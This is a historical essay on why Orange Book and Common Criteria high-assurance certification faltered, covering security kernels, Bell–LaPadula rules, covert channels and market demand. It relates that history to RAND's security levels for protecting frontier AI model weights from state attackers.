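# Why high-assurance computing certification faltered and what that means for securing frontier AI

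## High-assurance systems, certification and Security Level 5

High-assurance computing is the attempt to build computer systems with strong evidence that their protections will hold against a skilled attacker. The evidence comes from analysis, mathematical proof and independent review. The US military began funding research on such systems around 1970. In 1983 the Defense Department published graded criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book, which government evaluators used to certify commercial products. Few products reached the top grade, and those that did sold poorly.

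Interest in high-assurance systems has returned because of artificial intelligence. Companies that train the most capable AI models hold files that foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal. A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force wants those companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, a degree of protection called Security Level 5, or SL5 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). How much the earlier failure of high-assurance certification matters for this goal depends on why it failed, and there are at least three competing explanations.

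### Sharing one machine

Early computers ran programs one after another in batches, so an agency with secrets could lock the machine in a vault and control who entered. Time-sharing ended that arrangement in the 1960s by letting many people use one computer at once from terminals in different rooms or buildings. Different users' programs and data now sat in main memory at the same time, and the users worked out of sight of each other and of the operators. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the military's worry about computer security to this change.

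Universities did much of the early work on time-sharing, and they mostly wanted to stop one user's program from overwriting another's. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, told a conference in 1967 that the military had to plan for malice as well as accidents. Programs "must be considered to be hostile", Peters said, and a machine holding classified data had to block unauthorised reading as firmly as unauthorised writing. Some products on the market blocked only unauthorised writing. Peters thought a properly designed operating system would fix this and probably cost no more than 10 percent extra.

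*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives two examples of what the Air Force wanted. Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It therefore wanted to process classified information on mainframes that it shared with uncleared users. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models on the same system where analysts would apply them to Top Secret data.

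Both were asking for multilevel security, in which one computer holds data of several classifications, serves users with different clearances, and gives each user only what that user's clearance allows. US classifications rise from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and special categories, such as the one for nuclear weapons information, can apply at more than one level. Without multilevel security, an agency had to process each level on a separate machine or at a separate time. A panel that the Air Force convened in 1972 under the consultant James Anderson estimated that this wasted $100 million a year.

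The Anderson panel also found that no existing system could do the job. "Tiger teams" (groups ordered to break in) succeeded whenever they attacked an operating system, and they seemed to keep succeeding after its owners had spent heavily on patches.

### A part small enough to analyse

Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the panel, thought that patching could never show that a system was secure. A system may survive a break-in attempt only because the attacker lacked imagination. Confidence would require a complete analysis of the protection mechanism, which nobody can do for a whole operating system. Schell proposed putting every decision about access into one mechanism small enough to analyse completely.

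The Anderson panel called this idea a reference monitor and set three requirements for any implementation. It must be tamperproof, so that no program can alter it. The system must invoke it on every access, so that no program can reach data by another route. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody could establish that it meets the first two.

A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. Its software runs directly on the machine, beneath the rest of the operating system, which can access files only through the kernel. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in the operating system cannot leak data. The Mitre Corporation, a research contractor to the Air Force, built a demonstration kernel for a Digital Equipment minicomputer. That kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, and later ones were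 much larger.

Keeping the kernel small also helped guard against developers who might plant a backdoor. When Digital Equipment built a kernel for its VAX computers, it kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, off the company's internal network. It could hardly have imposed those restrictions on everyone working on a full operating system.

The Orange Book used a broader term, the trusted computing base, for all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. In a kernel-based system, it consists of the kernel and a few supporting components. In an ordinary commercial system, where the maker added security late and spread it through the system, it can include the entire operating system. The more code the trusted computing base contains, the less confidence anyone can have in it.

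### Two rules about reading and writing

A kernel needs a policy to enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the standard one at Mitre in the 1970s. Their model consists of subjects (users, and the programs running on their behalf) and objects (chiefly files). Every subject and object has a label, made up of a classification and a set of categories. One label dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. The two rules are then short:

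- **No reading up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's.
- **No writing down.** A subject may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's.

Under the rules, an analyst logged in at Secret may read Secret and Unclassified files and write to Secret ones, but may not write to an Unclassified file. A clerk logged in at Unclassified may not read a Secret file but may still add to it without seeing its contents, because moving information to a higher level discloses no secrets.

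Offices that handled paper had no formal ban on writing down because they trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into open files. There is no similar basis for trusting software. Suppose an adversary writes a useful text editor and the analyst runs it. The editor works as advertised, but it also opens a Secret file and copies the contents into an Unclassified file where the adversary can collect them. Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of the Anderson panel, introduced the name Trojan horse for such a program. It runs with the analyst's authority, so the rule against reading up doesn't stop it from opening the Secret file. The rule against writing down prevents the copying. The kernel compares the two labels and refuses to let a Secret subject write to an Unclassified object, so nobody has to inspect the editor.

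This works only because the analyst cannot change the rule. Under discretionary access control, which most computers offered, a file's owner decides who may open it, so a Trojan horse running with the owner's permissions can give others access. Mandatory access control bases access on labels that neither users nor their programs can change.

Bell and LaPadula also proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted operation keeps a secure system secure, then no sequence of operations can make it insecure. An evaluator could therefore check each operation separately, without checking their combinations.

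Real systems needed exceptions to the ban on writing down. In MacKenzie and Pottinger's example, the program that manages printing must read Top Secret documents and also send Unclassified ones to an Unclassified print queue, a combination the ban forbids. Designers exempted such programs as "trusted subjects", but each exempted program became part of the trusted computing base and had to be verified.

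A harder problem was that programs can communicate without writing to a file. They can use a covert channel, which is a way of passing information that the security model does not cover. Suppose a Trojan horse running at Top Secret and another program running at Unclassified both have access to an Unclassified file. The Trojan horse may read the file but not change it. Any practical system locks a file while a program is reading it and rejects attempts to write to it. The Trojan horse can therefore send a one by reading the file and a zero by leaving it alone, and the Unclassified program learns which by trying to write to the file. This leaks secrets one bit at a time without breaking either rule.

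Other channels depend on timing. One program keeps the processor busy until a chosen moment, and the other records when its own turn comes. Such channels are usually slow. Developers in the 1970s found that they could not remove every channel and that blocking them often made the machine much slower for legitimate users, so they settled for limiting how much information each could carry.

### What the Orange Book graded

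The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the definitive edition of the Orange Book, separates requirements for security features from requirements for assurance. Security features are what the system does, such as checking passwords, attaching labels and keeping logs. Assurance is the evidence that it does these things correctly and that nobody can get round them. A product can have many security features and very little assurance, and a buyer could not tell this from the brochure.

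Evaluating a product was also separate from approving its use at a particular site. The National Computer Security Center, a body inside the NSA, evaluated products without regard to where anyone would use them. The official responsible for an installation then had to decide whether it was fit to handle classified information, given its users, data and surroundings. The Department of Defense was explicit that passing the product evaluation did not settle this second question. The term "certification" can be confusing because the Orange Book reserved it for the assessment of a system in its setting, while historians such as MacKenzie and Pottinger also use it for the product's grade, which is how most people would understand it today.

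The grades ran from D to A1, and each included the requirements of the grade below. The table condenses the official summaries reprinted in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

| Class | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing: the product went through evaluation and failed to meet a higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users log in and can keep others out of their files; suits cooperating users with data of the same sensitivity |
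| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual accountability through logins and audit logs; no leftover data in reused storage |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels and mandatory access control over named subjects and objects; an informal statement of the policy model |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal policy model; mandatory control over all subjects and objects; a search for covert channels; a carefully structured trusted computing base |
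| B3 | Security domains | A trusted computing base that meets the reference monitor's requirements, without code that security does not need |
| A1 | Verified design | No new features; a formal specification of the design, verification of it against the policy model, and secure distribution to customers |

What a system does changes most between C2 and B1, where mandatory access control begins. Above B1, a growing share of the extra work goes into assurance. Between B3 and A1 practically all of it does, so a user at a terminal could not have told a B3 system from an A1 system.

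A1 required proof of the design only. The developer wrote a formal specification of the trusted computing base and then showed, by a mixture of formal and informal techniques, that it agreed with the security model. A manual comparison and testing were enough to show that the running code matched the specification. An early draft of the criteria included a class A2, with proof down to the source code. Lipner notes that the published version replaced it with a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1. The tools of the day were too slow. On one early project that did verify its code, trained specialists managed perhaps two to six lines per working day, and fewer than 200 people had the training.

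Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who created a leading theorem prover, called design proof a "travesty of mathematical proof" because one team could write the code while an unrelated team wrote and checked the specification. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI disagreed. He thought that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong, that formal work is most useful for exposing design flaws, and that a vendor would in any case be three or four versions ahead by the time an evaluation finished.

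At the end of the 1990s an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. It grades assurance separately from features. The vendor states what the product should do, and an evaluation assurance level (EAL) records how rigorously the evaluators checked it. EAL1 requires functional testing, and EAL2 adds some examination of the product's structure. EAL3 requires methodical testing, and EAL4 adds methodical design and review. EAL5 requires a semiformal design, written in a notation with defined rules but without full mathematics, and EAL6 requires semiformal verification of that design. EAL7, the nearest equivalent of A1, requires formal verification of the design. A high EAL shows that the evaluators checked the vendor's claims rigorously, but those claims may be modest.

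### Model weights and the five security levels

Today's AI companies have a different secret to protect, their models' weights. These are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they determine what it can do. RAND, a US policy research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who copied the finished weights would avoid the expense of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would also skip the data gathering and research, and could run the model for a fraction of a cent per word without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

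The size of model weights helps the defender. The largest models of 2024 took up terabytes, and a covert channel carrying a thousand bits a second would need about 250 years to leak a single terabyte. But the same channel could leak the key to an encrypted copy in under a second, so size protects the weights only while the keys are also safe.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each.

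| Level | The attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which the top states can each run more than 100 a year |
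| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations to which they give top priority |

RAND's definition of SL5 is weaker than its definitions of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, whereas for SL5 RAND asked only that somebody could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of its attacker's operations. Thiergart and colleagues have since assumed that the SL5 attacker can mount an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades.

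In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Its researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, although the researchers had tried to choose measures that required development work but no new science. They expected that a company would probably need help from the national security community, and that some of the work could take years. The experts they consulted disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

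That verdict dates from 2024, and part of it has since changed. RAND's later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, concluded that operators could use proven technologies to build very secure data centres for running finished models. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the report recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training new models is harder to secure because staff change the code every day.

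SL5 and the Orange Book's A1 class are each the top level of their scale, but the scales grade different things. An Orange Book class applied to a product. Evaluators examined how the maker controlled design changes and shipped copies to customers, but the official who approved the customer's site was responsible for judging its building, staff and habits. SL5 applies to a whole organisation, including its networks, buildings, machines, employees and suppliers. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a lab with a perfect kernel falls short if a spy can bribe a technician to carry out a disk. A lab could buy and install an A1 product, but to reach SL5 it has to secure its entire organisation. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance and did not name anyone to check the result.

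## What happened to the certified systems, 1970 to 2014

The Defense Department spent most of the 1970s paying contractors to build secure systems before it appointed a body to check computer security. The effort began in 1967, when a large defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it also used for a classified aircraft project. The department realised that it had no policy on such sharing and set up a task force. The task force, led by Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, reported in February 1970.

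### Two reports and a cancelled project

Ware's task force concluded that the technology of the late 1960s could not protect classified information on a machine that uncleared people also used. Military Airlift Command wanted such a machine. The task force did not expect commercial operating systems to provide this protection either, since their makers had not designed them with security controls. The report was itself classified at first, so hardly anyone outside the defence world could read it.

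One existing system, ADEPT-50, did keep track of classifications. The System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off, had written it for an IBM mainframe with money from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ADEPT-50 gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened during the session, and only people entitled to see all those earlier files could open the new one. Marvin Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls Pentagon users producing files that none of their colleagues could open. In 1969, Air Force reviewers judged ADEPT-50 too risky and too limited, and several projects that had planned to use it wound down, although it stayed in service elsewhere into the 1970s.

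Roger Schell complained that Ware's task force had listed the problems and offered almost no solutions, so the panel he commissioned under James Anderson proposed a research programme in October 1972. It would cost $8 million, about a month's share of the $100 million a year that the panel thought the Air Force was losing. Once the research was complete, the government would issue a specification and suppliers would bid to meet it. Lipner, who took part in the panel's work, was later surprised that its report did not discuss the commercial computer industry, which designed products for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many. The panel did foresee that computers would become cheap enough for every user to have one, but it thought people would still need secure systems because they would want to share data.

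The main project to come out of this was Project Guardian, an attempt to rebuild the Multics operating system around a security kernel. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs had designed Multics with security in mind, and Honeywell sold it. Schell had already persuaded the Air Force Data Service Center to buy a version with security labels but no kernel. Guardian was supposed to add the kernel and a smaller Honeywell machine, the Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), which would sit between the mainframe and its users' terminals.

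The Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell were to fund the new Multics. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully funded the project. The arrangement collapsed in 1976, while the system was still early in design. ARPA then continued the research through at least four smaller projects, including SCOMP. Researchers on another, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had verified 35 to 40 percent of its kernel when work stopped.

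The Pentagon was also relying on a kernel for Autodin II, a network that would carry data of several classifications. Late in 1976 it gave the contract to a team under Western Union, whose design depended on the kernel and formal verification. The losing team had proposed a simpler network, like ARPA's Arpanet with encryption added. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the request for proposals had not properly defined a kernel or the formal work required, and the meaning of "formal specification" was disputed in court. Autodin II eventually won security certification, but two and a half years late, and by then there were doubts about its cost and whether it would survive an attack. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1982 and revived the encrypted alternative.

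### From building systems to grading products

By that time the department had changed its strategy. Steve Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. Under his plan, manufacturers would build secure products for general sale, and the government would publish criteria and grade the products against them. Lipner writes that the origin of the idea is unclear, but notes that manufacturers disliked it less than building to a government specification.

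Walker wanted an open, civilian-friendly body to do the grading and proposed putting it in the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 1980 he explained this to Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA. Inman pounded the desk and said "I will never let that happen", then calmed down and offered to support a centre inside the NSA. Walker did not know that Inman had already agreed this with Walker's boss. MacKenzie and Pottinger, who interviewed Walker 13 years later, credit him with one important condition, that the centre should stay separate from the NSA's communications security organisation, which was used to working in secret and telling industry what to make. But the NSA merged its computer and communications security work in 1985 and absorbed the centre's evaluators in 1990.

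The centre opened in 1981 with Schell as deputy director. It evaluated products free of charge and published an Evaluated Products List, which manufacturers could cite in advertising and officials could cite when buying equipment.

The centre's staff first had to write the criteria. A Mitre proposal would have let developers choose requirements from a menu to suit each product. Schell successfully argued for a few fixed grades instead, on the grounds that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare rival security designs. The first public draft appeared in May 1982 and drew enough comments to fill file drawers. The centre published the Orange Book in August 1983, and it became a Defense Department standard in December 1985.

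The 1982 draft named systems that should fit each class up to A1, and the examples did not fare well. For B3 it named the kernel-based Multics from Project Guardian, which nobody had built. For C2 it named RACF, an IBM add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes. The centre evaluated RACF in 1984 and gave it a C1, the only one it ever awarded. Lipner remembers that RACF missed C2 because it did not prevent new files from containing leftover data from deleted ones, while Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist, says the reason was that IBM wanted to let customers switch off the audit log. In both accounts IBM was worried about slowing the machine down.

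The draft also listed four candidates for A1, and by 1990 only SCOMP had earned the rating. One of the others was a kernel for IBM's VM/370, which ran several operating systems side by side on one mainframe. Schaefer thinks it would have received a D, the failing grade, despite having the architecture and formal verification that A1 required. The kernel could not distinguish between people sharing one of those operating systems, and even the C classes required a system to control access by individual users.

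Evaluators and manufacturers also disagreed about what the criteria meant. In an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000, they argued over questions such as whether a channel for passing messages between programs was an "object" that needed access controls. By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products. Manufacturers thought this excessive and often wrote the documents only to satisfy the evaluators. The people who wrote the Orange Book could not settle these disputes because they often disagreed about what their own wording meant, so the centre issued formal interpretations, which took weeks to years each. Schaefer says that these always seemed to add requirements, a tendency known as "criteria creep", and that some manufacturers abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete during the wait.

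### The A1 systems

SCOMP, the small machine from Project Guardian, was the first system to reach A1. NSA's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992) dates the rating to 24 December 1984, although MacKenzie and Pottinger give 1985. Honeywell had turned it into a standalone 16-bit minicomputer with an extra hardware module to control access to memory. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, as did the trusted software outside it. The verification tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so the developers did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version.

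No other system reached A1 until 1991. One that did that year was Blacker, a set of devices the System Development Corporation designed to secure the Defense Data Network. Its development began in 1984, and it received the rating after "5 years of very detailed" evaluation.

The company had learned from its work on Autodin II, where one team wrote the formal specification while another wrote the code. The code was finished first and no longer matched the design, so the specification writers had to work backwards from the code. On Blacker, the programmers took classes in the formal notation, and the formal team had to check the quality of the design documents and the code. Even so, the team wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it had the right amount of detail. The proof also left out much of what Blacker did. The developers judged that treating its communications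 security functions formally was beyond the state of the art, so they proved only that the design obeyed the Bell–LaPadula rules.

Lipner counts four A1 evaluations, but it is not certain which they were. SCOMP was one. A network server from Boeing was probably another, since the centre accepted it as an A1 candidate in 1988 and the NSA's catalogue listed it among evaluated products in January 1992. Schaefer mentions an A1 rating for GEMSOS, an operating system evaluated as a network component. Blacker does not appear beside the Boeing server on the catalogue's page of network components, perhaps because the Defense Department had sponsored it for its own network and the list was meant for commercial products. In that case the fourth evaluation was probably a repeat of one of the other three.

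Some systems came close to getting a grade but never did. Digital Equipment cancelled the VAX kernel in 1990, after a successful trial with customers. Richard Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, describes an email guard based on another kernel, LOCK, which passed its proofs and tests and went into use at the NSA but never completed an A1 evaluation.

### Seventy-six evaluations

Lipner gives the centre's complete record from 1984 to 1998, which the table divides at the end of 1990.

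| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

Four out of five evaluations were at C2 or B1, and 28 of the 76 came in 1994 and 1995. The evaluations covered fewer than 76 different products, because manufacturers often had new versions of a product evaluated too. Digital Equipment, for example, put three versions of one operating system through evaluation between 1994 and 1996. The same thing happened in the higher classes, where several entries are versions of SCOMP or of a secure Xenix that IBM had originally built. Lipner says that nobody began a new system aimed at B2 or above after the late 1980s. At least one new system did enter evaluation after that, a version of Unix that AT&T submitted for B2 in March 1991, according to the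 NSA's catalogue.

The Orange Book's planners had expected manufacturers to quickly get their existing products through C2, add mandatory access control to reach B1, and then start on what the planners regarded as the real work, the systems at B2 and above. The centre's staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They assumed mandatory controls would soon be everywhere, so late in the drafting they tightened B1's rules to make programs written for a B1 system behave the same way on higher-rated systems.

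Hardly any manufacturer moved its products up to higher assurance levels. Smith writes in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* that the hoped-for upgrades of standard operating systems to high assurance "never happened". Almost every system that completed a high-assurance evaluation became a special-purpose product for the military or the intelligence agencies, and the few exceptions, such as Multics, failed commercially. Smith's later charts, which run to 2006 and include the schemes that followed the Orange Book, show very few products changing their assurance level.

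### "C2 by '92"

In the late 1980s the centre lowered its goal. A 1987 government policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted the policy under the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 systems could not support multilevel security, which was the original purpose of the effort.

More products reached the list, although the busiest year was 1994, two years after the date in the slogan. Most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and soon a government buyer could hardly find a commercial one without that rating. Daniel Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, credits the policy with improving the security of Windows NT, on which Microsoft based its later versions of Windows.

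It is less clear how much protection the rating gave. As of 1996, NT's C2 rating applied only to a stand-alone machine with its floppy drives disabled. A veteran of the evaluation programme who replied to Faigin thought that most evaluated products were in unrealistically limited configurations and typically years behind the market, but also believed that manufacturers' engineers had learned a great deal from the evaluators and made better products as a result, including products that nobody evaluated. Lipner agrees that features from C2 became common but considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

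### The Common Criteria and the 2014 statement

Only American manufacturers could use the NSA's evaluation programme, so other countries set up their own. Several, mostly in Europe, adopted a common standard called ITSEC, which graded assurance separately from features, as the Common Criteria later did. By 1993 ITSEC evaluations outnumbered those under the Orange Book. They were also cheaper. One manufacturer put the cost of an Orange Book B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s at $2.5 million, while the usual estimate for a roughly comparable ITSEC evaluation was $1 million. Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic often had to pay for both. Windows NT, for example, went through the Orange Book process in 1995 and ITSEC in 1996.

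Under the Common Criteria, which replaced both schemes, commercial laboratories did the evaluations and governments agreed to recognise many of one another's results. Measured by the number of evaluations, the scheme was a success. The Orange Book programme had usually completed about five a year, whereas Smith found between 200 and 300 a year under the Common Criteria from 2007 to 2013. The products evaluated ranged from smart cards to the devices that record the mileage of European lorries.

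Few of the evaluations involved high assurance. The largest group was at EAL4, which some specialists considered barely tolerable, and Smith called the number at higher levels "depressingly small". An EAL4 evaluation cost between $150,000 and $350,000 and took from nine months to just over two years, according to US government figures from 2006. Many companies did not have their products evaluated. When Smith checked the products that security magazines reviewed in 2003 and 2004, only about 3 to 6 percent had been through an evaluation, though the share for firewalls was nearer 20 percent.

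In its first years, the Common Criteria involved much the same paperwork as the Orange Book. By 2005, some of the national government bodies that ran it were questioning whether this paperwork achieved anything. They eventually decided that examining a product's design in detail brought no benefit, and replaced this examination with narrow lists of security features and tests to check that each feature worked.

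In March 2014 the US body that had inherited the NSA centre's role applied this reasoning to operating systems, the products the Orange Book was written for. It said that broad evaluation of a general-purpose operating system did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that it would test only specific features from then on. Lipner found that one high-assurance system from the Orange Book era was still on sale at that point, an updated SCOMP that the defence company BAE Systems sold as STOP.

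## The view that buyers did not want high-assurance systems

The simplest explanation for this record is that hardly anyone wanted to buy the systems. Steven Lipner has made that case most fully. *Oral history interview with Steven B. Lipner* (2012) covers Lipner's work on the Anderson panel, on security models at Mitre, and at Digital Equipment, where Lipner helped lead the attempt to build an A1 system and later, as a manager, cancelled it. Lipner is therefore a first-hand source, but is also defending the decision to cancel.

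### Too few customers to change the product

A company could often reach C2 by tidying up an operating system it already had, but B2 and above required most companies to rebuild the system's core. A company will do that only if it expects enough extra sales to cover the cost. Lipner argues that the government was not "a sufficient market to fundamentally change the way that vendors built products".

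High-assurance systems needed commercial customers to create enough demand, and the Orange Book's planners assumed that they would. Lipner's 1982 conference paper was one of the few on mandatory controls in commercial applications. By his account, it was clear by 1990 that commercial customers did not require these controls and would not use them.

MacKenzie and Pottinger explain why. A bank has no Secret or Top Secret files and its staff hold no clearances, so it has little to put on the labels. Banks also worried less about someone reading a record than about someone altering it, and the Bell–LaPadula rules were designed to prevent unauthorized reading. The rules let an Unclassified clerk add to a Secret file, so they would not protect a ledger from improper entries. Companies and civilian agencies also did not think they faced attackers like the military's. They wanted roughly the features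 of the C classes and were not much concerned about the low assurance that came with them.

Lipner adds that government customers did not value the required changes either. The evidence for this is mixed. Informal reports suggested that mandatory controls were useful at the Air Force Data Service Center. But when the Naval Research Laboratory tried the Bell–LaPadula rules on military email, in a project called the Military Message Experiment, the result was almost unusable. The rules suit email poorly because someone who has logged in at Secret to read the day's messages may not reply to an Unclassified one, since that would be writing down to a lower level. This was a problem for the Orange Book because email was about to become one of the main uses of computers.

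If government is too small a customer and everyone else is uninterested, a manufacturer does best to get only the lowest grade that government buyers insist on. Most manufacturers did roughly that, but many did not keep it up. Smith found this by grouping evaluations under all the national schemes up to 2005 by company. Smith's explanation is that evaluation pays only for a company that builds a permanent organisation to handle it and gets its marketing staff used to promoting the result. Other companies saw "too much cost for too little benefit".

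### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment got further than most before it gave up. It conceived the VAX security kernel in 1981, two years before the Orange Book came out, and a feasibility study in 1982 was favourable. Like IBM's VM/370, the kernel ran several ordinary operating systems side by side. A research prototype was running by 1984, but turning it into something customers could try took another five years, and full external testing began only in late 1989.

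The kernel's size probably caused some of the delay. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, whereas SCOMP's had about 10,000 lines. The larger kernel's formal specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but the team never completed it, and Lipner later admitted that the formal work and the programming had never been properly linked. In a 1991 retrospective that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, Paul Karger and four colleagues were nevertheless confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. They called the outside test "highly successful".

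By then the product was badly out of date. The VAX model it ran on was near the end of its life, slow and expensive compared with the company's newer machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of linking computers within a building, and potential users complained. More fundamentally, the kernel was made for time-sharing, but customers were moving to workstations, powerful desktop computers with one user each. Lipner told Pottinger in 1993 that the company had been ready to offer an A1 time-sharing system "in a world that had largely moved to work stations".

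Digital Equipment had plans to deal with all of this, but they would have cost money that, in Lipner's words, "we could not convince ourselves the market would ever repay us". He cancelled the project in 1990 because he thought this was better business than "shipping the product and living with an unprofitable offering".

Some of the developers disagreed and thought there were enough potential users. The kernel never went on sale, so there are no sales figures to settle the argument. The cancellation does show how an informed manager rated its prospects, and the timing makes that judgment stronger evidence. Nine years of spending could not be recovered, so the decision depended only on whether future sales would cover the cost of the remaining work. Lipner thought they would not, even though that work was presumably much less than the whole project.

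This was a judgment about customers rather than the design. Two decades later, Lipner returned to the kernel with Mary Ellen Zurko, who had worked on the 1991 retrospective, and Trent Jaeger. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) offers people who might build such a system again lessons on access control, layering, keeping a system small and verifying it.

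### What Honeywell and IBM did next

SCOMP is better evidence than the VAX kernel in one respect, because customers could buy it. Fewer than 30 did, and the original version never broke even. With sales that low, recovering each million dollars of development cost takes more than $33,000 per machine.

Honeywell later decided to rework SCOMP for newer hardware and had to choose a grade to aim for. Its marketing staff studied how much larger the market would be for an A1 system than for a B3 one, and reported that "at best, you are maybe looking at 5 percent". The company decided to do no more formal work and settle for B3.

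The 5 percent is roughly what Honeywell thought it could gain by adding the formal proof. It does not show how many customers wanted high assurance in general, because B3 is itself a demanding grade. Both this estimate and the sales figure come from a single telephone interview that Pottinger held with C. Bonneau in 1993, years after the events.

IBM's experience is harder to reconcile with hidden demand. In the mid-1980s it built a secure version of Xenix, a form of Unix for personal computers, and aimed for a B2 rating. Luckenbaugh (2025), the lead developer, recalls in *Government-Issue UNIX?* being the only person working on it until the summer of 1984, apart from an IBM manager and an academic consultant. The system ran on the kind of machine that customers were moving towards, so an ageing mainframe or minicomputer can't explain its troubles. Yet according to Lipner, IBM chose to give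 the system away instead of continuing to market it. It went to Trusted Information Systems, a security consultancy that Steve Walker had founded after leaving the Pentagon. Luckenbaugh dates the handover to 1989.

Walker's company then took the system through two B2 evaluations in the 1990s, which suggests that it saw some business in it. The market for secure Xenix probably suited a specialist consultancy but was too small to interest IBM.

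### How delay and price drove buyers away

So far this treats demand as something fixed, which manufacturers discovered when they tried to sell. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which the effort to reach a high grade itself drove customers away. It worked like this:

1. A manufacturer sets out to build a system with demonstrable security. The design and proof take years, and so can the evaluation.
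2. Competitors who are not trying for high security bring out newer machines in the meantime. When the secure system finally goes on sale, it is both more expensive than theirs and behind them technically.
3. A government agency has asked for strong security in its request for proposals. It compares what is on offer, waives or waters down the requirement, and buys the cheaper and more modern product.
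4. The manufacturer of the secure system sells few copies. Development costs much the same however many it sells, so each copy has to carry a larger share.
5. The higher unit cost makes the system harder still to sell, and the next manufacturer to consider building one can see what happened.

Export controls made the market smaller again, since they put obstacles in the way of sales even to close allies.

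The VAX kernel fits the early part of the circle well. Its hardware was up to date when the project began but old by the time of the outside test, and the developers left out Ethernet to save time, which made the product less attractive. The waivers are less well documented. Bonneau remembered requests for proposals that seemed to require strong security, but the requirements then "would be waived, watered down". MacKenzie and Pottinger do not say how many agencies did this, or what they bought instead.

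By the early 1990s the market's failure was so familiar that the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* included a chapter titled *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*. The chapter discussed customers' lack of awareness and the government's influence on the market. Awareness matters because customers can compare prices and speeds, and will notice a missing Ethernet connection, but cannot see assurance. The grades were meant to make assurance visible, but they could not make a purchasing officer care about it more than about price.

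The vicious circle and Lipner's point about commercial customers are different explanations for poor sales. A bank with no classified files would have had little use for a B2 system even if it had arrived on time at half the price, whereas an Air Force command with Secret and Top Secret users might well have bought one. Some later evidence on commercial demand comes from Oracle's Trusted Solaris, a version of a mainstream commercial operating system with mandatory controls. In 2015, Lipner saw little sign that people used it outside some specialised national security work.

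### Absent demand or unenforced demand

The waived requirements complicate Lipner's account. "The government was saying all along that they needed this type of system," Bonneau said, yet the market never grew as large as people expected. An agency that writes a strong security requirement has at least expressed a need, but it is unclear what it means when the agency then drops the requirement.

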